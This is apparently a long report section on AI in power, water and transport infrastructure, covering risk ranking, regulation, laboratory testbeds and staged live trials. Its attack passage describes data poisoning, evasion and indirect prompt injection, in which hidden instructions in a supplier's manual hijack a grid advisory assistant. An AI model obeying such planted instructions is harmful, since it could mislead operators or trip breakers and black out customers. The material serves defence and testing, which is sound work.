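| Forecasting demand | Informs plans | Hours to days | Usually, by using reserves | Possibly a whole region |
| Detecting anomalies | Raises alarms | Minutes to hours | Not if a missed fault causes damage | Those served by one site |
| Advising operators | Recommends actions | Minutes | Until somebody follows the advice | Depends on the advice |
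| Managing traffic | Changes signals | Seconds | The signal, but not a collision | Road users nearby |
| Direct control | Moves equipment | Less than a second to minutes | Not if equipment breaks | Possibly a whole region |

An electricity operator that serves 300,000 homes might have three AI systems. One, a forecasting tool, predicts that the next day's peak demand will be 570 megawatts, but the actual peak is 600. The error affects the whole region, but staff can see demand rising above the forecast over several hours and buy power from a neighbouring operator. The mistake costs money, but customers probably don't notice it.

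The operator's advisory assistant is an LLM that reads alarms and manuals and recommends which lines to switch. It has no formal authority, because a person carries out every step. But during a storm, with 40 alarms on the screen, that person may follow its advice without checking, which gives the assistant nearly as much authority as the operator.

The automatic controller belongs at the top of the risk scale. It disconnects some districts when a power station fails, so that the rest of the grid doesn't collapse. Simple relays normally do this job, and they have to act within seconds or less. An AI controller could disconnect 30,000 homes by mistake before anyone could read the alarm. If it failed to act when it should, the blackout could spread to the whole grid.

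This ranking considers only how serious a mistake would be, not how likely it is. A simple, well-tested controller may go wrong far less often than a chat assistant. A system's rank can also change. If the operator connects the forecasting tool to software that starts generators automatically, the tool ranks higher because a forecast error can start generators without human approval. Restricting the controller to small adjustments lowers its rank.

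### How attackers can manipulate these systems

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, revised in March 2025, sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker interferes and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. The attacker may want to disable a system, make its output wrong or extract private information. For generative AI, NIST adds the goal of getting the model to do something its developer forbids.

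In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. The forecasting tool is exposed to this if it regularly retrains on meter readings that an intruder could alter. Poisoning is slow, but it is hard to repair because staff have to find the bad data and retrain the model. In an evasion attack, the attacker gives misleading inputs to a running model without changing the model itself. The automatic controller, for example, could receive a false sensor measurement.

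Hidden instructions, for example in a supplier's manual, could hijack the advisory assistant, as they did the agents in CAISI's DeepSeek tests. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The forecasting tool is immune because it doesn't read instructions. The damage depends on the assistant's tools, and could range from bad advice if it only writes text to a blackout if it can open a breaker.

A compromised supplier could affect all three systems at once through a tampered model or a software update, and could also reach all of its other customers. Data theft is a less visible danger. CISA and its partners warn that readings such as pressures and voltages normally lose their value quickly but may persist inside a model trained on them. Collecting an operator's data in one place for training also gives an intruder more of the knowledge about the plant that attackers have often lacked.

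A taxonomy can't show which of these attacks are likely. The DHS study of adversarial AI has the more practical aim of exploring future threats and ways to reduce them, and CISA describes it as helping the department take a "risk-informed approach". For an operator, NIST's categories are probably most useful as a list of things to protect: training data, live inputs, the documents an assistant reads, and the software that suppliers send.

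### How they fail without an attacker

A model may become less accurate when conditions no longer resemble its training data, a problem known as drift. Rooftop solar panels, for example, reduce the power that homes draw from the grid at midday, so a forecasting tool trained before a town installed them will predict too much demand. Faulty sensors also make a model's output less accurate, and a sensor stuck on a plausible value is worse than one that goes dead because the fault is harder to notice.

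LLMs can also invent plausible but false information. The agencies conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

People contribute to failures too. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. False alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose that a detector checks a transformer every hour, or 8,760 times a year. It catches both of the year's two real faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks, which gives about 88 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

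$$\frac{2}{2+88} \approx 2\%.$$

Staff who investigate 90 alarms to find two faults will soon stop responding quickly. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that indicate real faults to only about 18%, so a detector advertised as almost perfect may still be nearly useless in a control room. Staff who rely on AI for years may also forget how to run the equipment by hand, which they will have to do when the AI fails.

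Shared dependence on one model makes separate failures happen together. Imagine ten utilities of equal size whose demand forecasts are typically off by 5%. If their errors are independent, some forecasts will be too high and others too low, and the typical error in total demand is only

$$\frac{5\%}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 1.6\%.$$

If all ten utilities use the same model and it misjudges a heatwave, their errors don't cancel out and the combined forecast is off by 5%. Each utility could test its forecasting tool carefully and still miss this risk, because it depends on which tools the neighbouring utilities bought.

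### The EU's test

The EU's AI Act classifies some AI as high-risk because it is part of a product that other safety laws cover, such as a medical device or a railway system, and some because of how it is used. An AI system used in infrastructure falls into the second group if its provider intends it as a "safety component" in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk AI is legal, but it must meet requirements including those for accuracy and human oversight.

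The EU rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the new text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, convenience or automation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the recitals in Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk.

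Two months earlier, the European Commission had published a narrower reading of the test in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). To fall in the high-risk category, the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop. Systems used only for cybersecurity are outside the category, as is AI in the nuclear parts of a power station. An independent backup that would prevent the harm also counts against classifying a system as high-risk.

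By this reading, the electricity operator's automatic controller is probably high-risk. The forecasting tool isn't, because the draft excludes demand forecasting where other equipment handles safety. The assistant is harder to classify. Under the draft, adding a human supervisor doesn't change a system's classification, yet a tool that warns of coming outages is excluded partly because it leaves the decision to the control room. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about "critical functions" but not if it merely enriches the operator's decision-making, and an engineer could reasonably describe the same software either way.

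The draft may also conflict with the amended Act. It gives the example of a tool that forecasts imbalances on the grid. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability and disrupt the supply, but says the link to any harm is too indirect for the tool to be high-risk. The new definition depends on whether a failure would endanger health and safety, which a long blackout can do. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the failure route covers systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety. An operator that relied on the draft alone could therefore misclassify its system.

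The Commission also reads the Act as covering only organisations that a national government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate directive. Governments choose these partly by how many people depend on them. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that an identical system at an undesignated organisation is outside the category. This keeps the burden off small utilities, but a faulty dosing controller is just as dangerous to people who drink a small town's water.

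The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), amendments in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs a controller in 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to comply, and controllers can stay in service for decades.

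One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's rules for infrastructure will apply. It regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in areas listed in the law. These include energy, drinking water, health care, transport and nuclear facilities. A company must check whether its system is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If the system is high-impact, the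 company must manage the risks, arrange human supervision and keep records.

The Korean category doesn't depend on whether the AI is a safety component, so it could include the electricity operator's forecasting tool if a bad forecast had serious enough effects. That avoids some of the EU's fine distinctions, but makes the category's scope depend heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted. The penalties are also mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

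The United States has no equivalent federal category for AI in infrastructure and relies on sector regulators and voluntary guidance. Large grid operators must follow compulsory reliability and cybersecurity standards whether or not their software uses AI. One advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a faulty controller counts as AI before the rules apply. But protection varies from sector to sector. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water utilities' cybersecurity, then withdrew the instruction after a legal challenge. Crichton and colleagues call the result a "fractured regulatory landscape" and found that operators' money and expertise also vary widely between and within sectors.

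### The joint guidance on AI in OT

The guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 is voluntary, but it sets out what an operator should do more specifically than the laws do. Its four principles are to understand AI's risks, decide whether AI suits the job, assign responsibility for it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

CISA and the other agencies tell operators to consider whether AI suits the job, and to check whether an established technology would do before they buy a more complicated one. In a hypothetical example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets in advance, which will let it judge whether the purchase worked. The targets include 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms.

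Much of the technical advice is about limiting what a hacked or faulty model could reach. Operators should send data out of the OT network to the AI rather than give the AI a permanent connection into the network. They should be able to switch off AI features and return to ordinary automation or manual control. They should also ask suppliers where their models run, whether the product works without the internet, and whether the supplier will tell them if it finds that the AI gives bad advice. The law firm Pillsbury expects suppliers to face more such demands. A large power company can put them in a contract, but a town water utility may have to accept whatever the manufacturer offers.

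The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision. This works for the advisory assistant if the person has time to think and other instruments to check against. It can't work for a controller that has to act in less than a second. For that controller, the agencies' advice on safety thresholds is more useful. Engineers decide in advance what the controller may do, and separate equipment takes over if it goes outside those limits. The limits would differ from plant to plant and the guidance doesn't give figures for them, so each operator has to work them out and test them.

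## Testing infrastructure AI in laboratories

An electricity operator can find many of an AI system's faults in a laboratory, where a mistake doesn't cut off anyone's power. The controller that automatically disconnects districts when a power station fails needs the most thorough testing, because it acts too fast for staff to correct it.

### Limits before results

Testers start by writing down the controller's task and the limits it must stay within. For example, it might have to act within half a second, disconnect no more than 30,000 homes at a time and never cut off a hospital. They should set these limits before the first run, because once they have results it is tempting to pick limits that the controller has already met. *A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility* (Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes EnerTEF, a European test facility where developers,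 grid operators, technical experts and regulators agree on the scenarios and the criteria for success. Involving all these groups helps because a developer working alone might not know, for instance, that one of the districts contains a dialysis clinic.

Testers of an advisory assistant have to check whether its advice is correct, however well it reads. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), AI agents look for pairs of failures that would overload a simulated grid. The benchmark checks their reports against hidden engineering calculations, so an agent can't earn a good score by describing a harmless failure persuasively.

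### Simulations, digital twins and real hardware

The cheapest test environment is a simulation, a program that calculates how power would flow through a grid after each of the AI's actions. Testers can run it thousands of times. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) used a simulated network with 59 transmission lines. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if overloads caused the grid to fail.

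But a simulation can get important details wrong. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) points out that an AI trained on a simulated grid has not learned how long real circuit breakers take to open and close, and that researchers seldom report real-world results. If the grid's frequency is falling by one hertz per second, a breaker that opens 0.2 seconds later than expected lets it fall another 0.2 hertz, which could set off further disconnections.

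A digital twin is a simulation of a particular installation, kept up to date with live measurements. It can show how the controller would behave on the operator's own grid under current conditions, provided the twin still matches the grid. EnerTEF keeps its twins and the real equipment on a common clock. Testers set how far a twin may differ from the measurements, and the experiment switches to a fallback if the error or delay gets too large.

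In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a simulated process. For a power grid, a fast computer calculates the voltage and frequency and produces the electrical signals that sensors would send. The computer then reads the controller's response, calculates its effect and sends the next signals. This lets engineers test the controller's real software and timing, and if it disconnects a district, only the simulation is affected. Engineers can also add real power equipment, such as the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

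Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, used several of these stages to test an AI system that steadies voltage by coordinating inverters and batteries. According to Sandia Lab News' *As data-center demand grows*, the team first ran simulations, then connected the system to commercial inverters, and finally tried it at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. Testing with real equipment let the team see whether the system still performed well when messages arrived late, since simulations can miss communication problems.

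### Ordinary days, rare days and deliberate damage

Testers also need a baseline, which is usually the performance of the equipment that the AI would replace. A controller that saves the grid in 98 of 100 simulated emergencies does worse than the old relays if they save it in 99. At a Texas site, Sandia ran its system for one day and left it off for another. Voltage was closer to the target with the system on, but the weather and demand may have differed. In a laboratory, testers can replay the same day with and without the AI.

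Most days are ordinary, so testers first check that the controller doesn't disconnect anyone without reason. Then they try rare conditions, which they must define in advance. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a cold snap as at least three days in a row with minimum temperatures in the lowest 5% for that month. Extreme weather made up only 6.2 to 9.8% of the test hours on its five grids. A random sample of days would contain few extreme ones, so testers should select extreme days deliberately.

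Next, researchers attack the AI, for example by feeding it false sensor readings. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes a project called STAISYS, which will build AI into emulated energy systems and simulate attacks on it. The researchers plan to design the experiments statistically so they can estimate both the damage and the uncertainty in each result.

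Testers then disrupt the AI's inputs and connections. They might unplug one sensor, freeze another at a plausible value, delay messages or cut a data link, first separately and then together. They should pay particular attention to parts that several devices share. If the controller and its backup relay rely on the same frequency sensor, a fault in that sensor disables both, and a tester who examines each device on its own may miss it.

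The last step is to test whether people or simpler equipment can take over. For the advisory assistant, control-room staff could work through a simulated storm in which the assistant starts giving bad advice without warning. Testers would measure how long the staff take to notice and how long they then need to get the grid running safely without it. Some sessions should contain no failure, or the staff will learn to expect one.

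Testers switch off the automatic controller in the middle of a simulated emergency to check that its fallback, ordinary relays, can take over. Staff then practise reconnecting districts in an order that doesn't overload the grid again.

### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built two platforms for testing energy AI. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced the first, Mjölnir, on 14 April. Users upload a model that supports grid planning or operations and run attacks on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker compromises it. Users can also compare several models to see which is most robust and by how much.

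The announcement doesn't explain how Mjölnir calculates its scores. A common way to measure manipulation is to compare a model's error $E$ on clean and tampered data:

$$\text{loss under attack} = E_{\text{attacked}} - E_{\text{clean}}.$$

Suppose one forecasting tool's error rises from 2% to 9% under attack, while another's rises from 3% to 5%. The first is more accurate on an ordinary day, but its error rises by seven percentage points under attack, compared with two for the second. An operator that gets its weather data from an outside supplier might reasonably prefer the second. The comparison is fair only if both tools faced equally strong attacks.

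Testers often check for data leakage by seeing whether an attacker could tell which records a model was trained on. They mix training records with records that weren't used in training, then run an attack that tries to tell them apart. If the attack identifies 70% of the training records but also wrongly flags 40% of the others, its advantage over random guessing is 30 percentage points. Such leakage matters if the records show, for example, how much electricity a particular military base uses.

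On 16 July, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to large language models and AI agents. A fixed benchmark tests different models on the same tasks, so only the model changes. In operation, an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, its tools and its environment.

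One of Stormbreaker's two main methods is "configuration transfer", in which testers change one or more of these components and measure the effect. For example, the electricity operator could move the assistant from a simulated city grid to a rural one while keeping its model and instructions the same. If the advice got worse, the change of grid would be the likely cause.

Three choices for each of the six components produce $3^6 = 729$ configurations, and a fixed benchmark with three models covers three of them. Testers who change one component at a time need to run only 13 configurations, but they will miss problems that appear only in combination, such as a tool that is safe under one set of instructions and dangerous under another.

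In "limit discovery", testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. They might start the assistant with ten simultaneous alarms and keep adding more. If the worst storm on record set off 40 alarms, an assistant that copes with 60 has some margin and one that fails at 45 has hardly any, but both would pass a benchmark with exactly 40.

The Department says that the platforms are for utilities, grid operators, suppliers and research organisations, but its announcements don't name anyone who has used them. No results from either platform seemed to be public by early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether a good score predicts fewer failures on a real grid. Utilities have good reason to hide their models' weaknesses, but the Department could still publish anonymous totals. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*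 says that organisations interested in Stormbreaker apply through a programme that already works with utilities to pilot new defences, so more information may follow.

### Testing energy AI in Europe

EnerTEF, which has published more about its work, links some smaller sites and five main ones, each with real energy equipment, digital twins and laboratories. Its builders have tried it on three practical problems: forecasting hydropower, coordinating a local grid with small generators, and managing energy use in municipal buildings. Sarmas and colleagues report that it helped them develop new models that worked better across different settings. This shows that the facility works, but they built it themselves, so a report from an independent operator would be more convincing.

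EnerTEF also makes it possible to train models on confidential grid data. Each site keeps its own data, trains the model locally and shares only the model's parameters or approved summaries. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the same problem by generating artificial records for 761 devices, along with nearly 25,000 operating documents. EnerTEF's models learn instead from real faults, including ones that a designer of artificial data might not think of.

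The EU is co-funding two similar projects, AI-EFFECT and EnergyGuard, according to Futurium, a European Commission website. AI-EFFECT has sites in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal. CORDIS's *Accelerating trustworthy AI for Europe's energy transition* explains that the German site will compare AI with traditional engineering methods, a baseline that many AI tests lack.

### Measuring a solar forecast

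A British forecasting system shows why testers need more than one measure. When clouds cover solar panels, other generators must make up the difference. So the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's grid, worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix on an AI system that predicts solar output. It was in use in the national control room by November 2025.

The most common measure is average error. In NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), it fell from 650 megawatts with the method NESO used in 2021 to 233 with the project's first AI models and 190 with the next version. The developers trained the models on 2020 data and tested them on 2021 data, a sound way to check that the models hadn't just memorised the answers.

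Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) says the system is 2.8 times as accurate as NESO's earlier tools. That figure matches the drop from 650 to 233 megawatts, which applied only to forecasts up to two hours ahead. NESO's *PV Nowcasting* reports an improvement of roughly 40% for forecasts up to eight hours ahead. Both figures may be right, but the 40% figure is more useful for planning an afternoon's supply.

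Averages also hide bad days. Suppose extreme weather accounts for 8% of hours. A tool's average error is then

$$0.92\,E_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.08\,E_{\text{extreme}}.$$

A low average error is weak evidence of how well a forecast will cope with extreme weather. If extreme weather makes up 8% of the test period, a tool with errors of 1% in ordinary weather and 5% in extreme weather averages 1.32%. Another with errors of 1.4% and 2% averages 1.45%, so it looks worse even though it is much more accurate in extreme weather. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia, 2026) reports an average error of 1.18% for forecasts of Texas demand. Its forecasting system relied mostly on temperature in normal conditions, but wind speed and precipitation had more influence during cold fronts and heatwaves. For the British system, NESO reports that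 using several weather forecasts together cut large errors by up to 12%. Open Climate Fix says the British system has halved large errors, presumably compared with the older tools.

The direction of a forecasting error also matters. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, note that underestimating demand can leave a grid short of power, while overestimating it mostly wastes money. They measure how much spare capacity would cover a model's shortfalls 99.5% of the time. But a model can do well on this measure by consistently overestimating demand, which they call "fake safety". In one of their tests on Californian data, training a model to avoid shortfalls raised its average overestimate from 109 to 1,862 megawatts. For solar power, overestimates are the dangerous errors, because an operator that expects too much sunshine may not have enough other generation ready.

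A forecasting system can lead to unsafe recommendations even though it only predicts a number. NESO tested how its forecasts would affect the reserve, the spare generation it keeps ready, and found that the reserve could be almost 100 megawatts smaller, which saves money. To check that the smaller reserve is also safe, testers should count how often it would have fallen short, and by how much.

The harm an attack causes also depends on how the operator uses the forecast. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated a local grid recovering from a blackout using AI demand forecasts. Manipulated weather data made the forecasts less accurate, and some stages of the recovery plan became unworkable. The same forecasting error might do no harm on a quiet day with plenty of reserve, so testers need to measure the attack's effect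 on the grid as well as on the forecast.

Finally, testers measure how long the system takes to recover. NESO reports that the solar forecasting service was available more than 99.5% of the time, which allows up to 44 hours a year without it. Staff would hardly notice if those hours were spread over five-minute gaps, but a single outage of nearly two days would be serious. They would have to go back to a less accurate forecast and restore the larger reserve. A recovery test should include the time this takes.

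### What a testbed leaves out

A testbed contains only what its builders know about and think to include. Sandia's team found that each site has its own hazards and mix of equipment. The simulation won't include a 30-year-old breaker that sticks in cold weather unless someone at the operator tells the builders about it. The computers can differ too. NESO's developers traced one bug to their own machines using several processors while the cloud server used one.

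Operators' habits are harder to reproduce. Engineers know when they are in a trial and will probably check the assistant's advice carefully. On a real night shift, they may be tired, or ignore an alarm that has been wrong for months. AI-EFFECT's Dutch site is adding AI to a research control room in Delft, which should make trials more realistic, but a few days there can't reproduce habits formed over years.

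Testers also can't plan for events that nobody has imagined, and they miss some predictable ones. For example, parts of NESO's forecasting code broke in a leap year.

The best reply to these objections is that some faults are too dangerous to create outside a testbed. No utility would let researchers damage a working power line to see how its AI responds. Idaho National Laboratory's *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)* (2026) describes a full-size grid on an 890-square-mile desert site, where staff can create electrical faults in any weather. Huffman's *TAIGR* (2025) reports that the laboratory plans to test AI-enhanced controls on this grid, which can carry up to 138,000 volts. At the project's first workshop, many suppliers admitted that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. Without testbeds, even imperfect ones, those products may get very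 little testing.

Laboratories can also repeat rare events, so testers could run a once-in-a-decade storm 300 times in a week. If the controller never failed, its true failure rate would probably be below 1%, but only for that storm as simulated.

Testing an AI grid controller in a laboratory is worthwhile, but it isn't enough on its own. A failure is more informative than a pass, because once testers have ruled out a fault in the simulation, they know of at least one situation that the controller can't handle. A pass justifies only a cautious trial on the real grid, starting in shadow mode, in which the controller receives live data but can't operate any switches.

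## Testing infrastructure AI in live operation

In a live trial, an AI system works with real equipment and customers while the operator limits the damage it can do. The operator gives the system a little control, waits for evidence, then decides whether to give it more.

### Five stages

The town water utility's AI system recommends when to run the pumps. A cautious trial at one pumping station could go through five stages:

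| Stage | Evidence needed to start | Worst likely harm | Supervision | Stop if | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Laboratory tests passed | None from its output | Engineers review its choices weekly | A choice would have emptied a tank | Disconnect the data feed |
| Advice to operators | No dangerous choices in shadow mode | An operator follows bad advice | Operators decide and act | Dangerous advice appears | Turn off the advice screen |
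| Action with approval | Engineers have explained every rejected recommendation | One wrong pump command | Operators approve each command | Staff approve a dangerous command | Run the pumps by hand |
| Limited automatic action | Hundreds of sound commands | One district loses water for some hours | Alarms and independent float switches | A float switch has to step in | Restart the old PLC program |
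| Wider use | A full year at one station, including a hot summer | Several districts lose water | Alarms and sample checks | One fault appears at two stations | Return stations to the previous stage |

In shadow mode, the system only records what it would have done, while staff run the pumps as before. This can reveal problems that a testbed leaves out, such as a level sensor that freezes every January. But it can't show the effects of the system's choices. If the system would have started a pump at 3 a.m. and the staff waited until 5, the tank level after 3 reflects the staff's decision. Engineers have to use a simulation again to calculate the level that the system's choice would have produced.

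The next two stages test the staff as well as the AI. If operators approve 400 commands in a row, the commands may all have been good, or the operators may have stopped reading them. Engineers can find out by occasionally inserting an obviously wrong command and blocking the pump from acting on it.

Before letting an AI system act alone, engineers have to limit the harm it can do. If a town's water tank holds 1,200 cubic metres and the town uses 300 an hour, a full tank lasts four hours with the pumps off. An alarm at the halfway mark gives a technician two hours to reach the pumping station. Letting the system run the tank lower might save electricity but would shorten that time. The old PLC program also has to stay installed, and staff should practise switching back to it before and during the trial.

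The electricity operator's automatic controller can't go through all five stages, because nobody can approve a command within half a second. It has to move from shadow mode straight to limited automatic action, perhaps in one district with the old relays still connected. That is a good reason to keep it in shadow mode for longer.

In 2016, an AI system that Google developed with its DeepMind division began recommending cooling settings for Google's data centres, which staff then applied. DeepMind announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that the AI was now controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it chose settings within limits that the operators had defined, and the local control system checked them again before acting. Operators could return to the old automatic rules at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings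 of around 30%. This is good evidence of efficiency but weaker evidence of safety, because the announcement didn't include how often the checks rejected a setting or operators took back control.

### How much a clean record proves

If a system with a failure rate of $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure, the method used for the 12 successes on AISI's Zero Energy range also gives an upper bound on $p$:

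$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, if a system completes $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. After 300 clean pump commands, the system could still fail 1% of the time, which at 20 commands a day would be a failure every five days. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean commands, or about four years. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the utility would need over 50% more commands to reach the same bound.

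### Utah's prescribing pilots

In health care, Utah is running staged trials of AI that prescribes medicines. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for one product while it watches the results. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes topical acne treatments to adults.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes Nolla's plan. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or a referral to a person. Before moving to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and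 physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

By the rule of three, if there were no failures among 100 patients, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. With no failures among 500, it could be as high as 0.6%, which would be 60 people if the app went on to treat 10,000. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second group as the next 500 or so patients, which would make about 600 in total and lower the upper limit to 0.5%.

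These bounds depend on what counts as a failure. In the first stage, physicians can correct a bad prescription before the patient receives it, so if no adverse events occur, that shows the AI and the physicians are safe together. To judge the AI alone, the state needs to know which prescriptions the physicians rejected and how much harm those would have done. The 95% target allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and if there are five, the true rate could be as high as 10%. Many disagreements about acne cream would be harmless, which makes acne a sensible place to start. Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL.

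The Utah Department of Commerce has set a stricter standard for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The department requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. The AI must also pass the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

A third company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. This is a good rule because 250 reviews spread evenly over ten classes would leave only 25 in each, and 25 renewals without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 11%.

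The American College of Physicians objected that agreement between Doctronic's AI and physicians doesn't alone show that the AI is safe to use independently. The objection is right, partly because both may rely on the same information. If a patient forgets to mention a new symptom, the AI and the physician can make the same mistake. Outcomes are better evidence, but they take longer to collect. About three months into the pilot, when physicians were still approving every renewal, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to deliberately misuse the system.

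### Why the true risk can be higher

The rule of three is valid only if the trials are independent, future conditions resemble those of the trials, and the system stays the same. Live trials of infrastructure rarely meet all three requirements.

Rare events are the most serious problem for the grid controller. Perhaps three times a year, a power station fails so suddenly that the operator has to disconnect some districts. A year in shadow mode would then provide three useful trials. The approximation is inaccurate for so few trials, but by the exact formula, a controller that succeeded in all three could still fail 63% of the time. The quiet days in between show only that it doesn't disconnect people without reason. Laboratory replays of emergencies can add to the evidence.

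Conditions also change. A pump trial that runs from October to March doesn't test the system in a heatwave, however many commands it includes, so a clean result can't replace a summer trial. Sending 140 commands in one mild week is closer to running one trial than 140, because the weather and the sensors are much the same each time. Operators can detect some later changes by monitoring for drift.

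A software update can make earlier evidence much less useful. If Nolla replaced its model after 400 patients, the record would mostly describe a system no longer in use. Restarting the whole trial after every small correction would be excessive and might discourage a company from fixing faults. A reasonable compromise is to replay past cases through the new version and return it to shadow mode for a while, longer after bigger changes.

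Driverless cars show how hard it is to gather enough evidence about rare harm. In RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that these cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation applies the rule of three to miles driven. A developer would probably update the software many times before its cars had driven that far.

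### Waymo's good average

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven a distance of that order. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it draws on far more experience of public roads than any laboratory could provide.

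On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

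Both findings can be right, because unusual situations hardly affect an average. Imagine that construction closures make up one mile in 10,000, and that human drivers crash equally often there and elsewhere. If a driverless car has 0.17 times the human crash rate on ordinary roads and 100 times the human rate in closures, its overall rate is

$$0.9999 \times 0.17 + 0.0001 \times 100 \approx 0.18$$

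times the human rate. That is 82% fewer crashes, the same as Waymo's figure, from a car that would be extremely dangerous to road workers. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may be nowhere near that bad in closures. But the average can't rule it out. It also counts only crashes that cause injuries, so it leaves out a car that drives into a closure and happens to miss everyone.

After the freeway incidents, California's DMV restricted Waymo's driving on the state's freeways, but its taxis kept running on city streets. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of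 its self-driving cars*. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that testing with trained specialists would continue, so in effect Waymo moved its freeway driving from commercial service back to testing.

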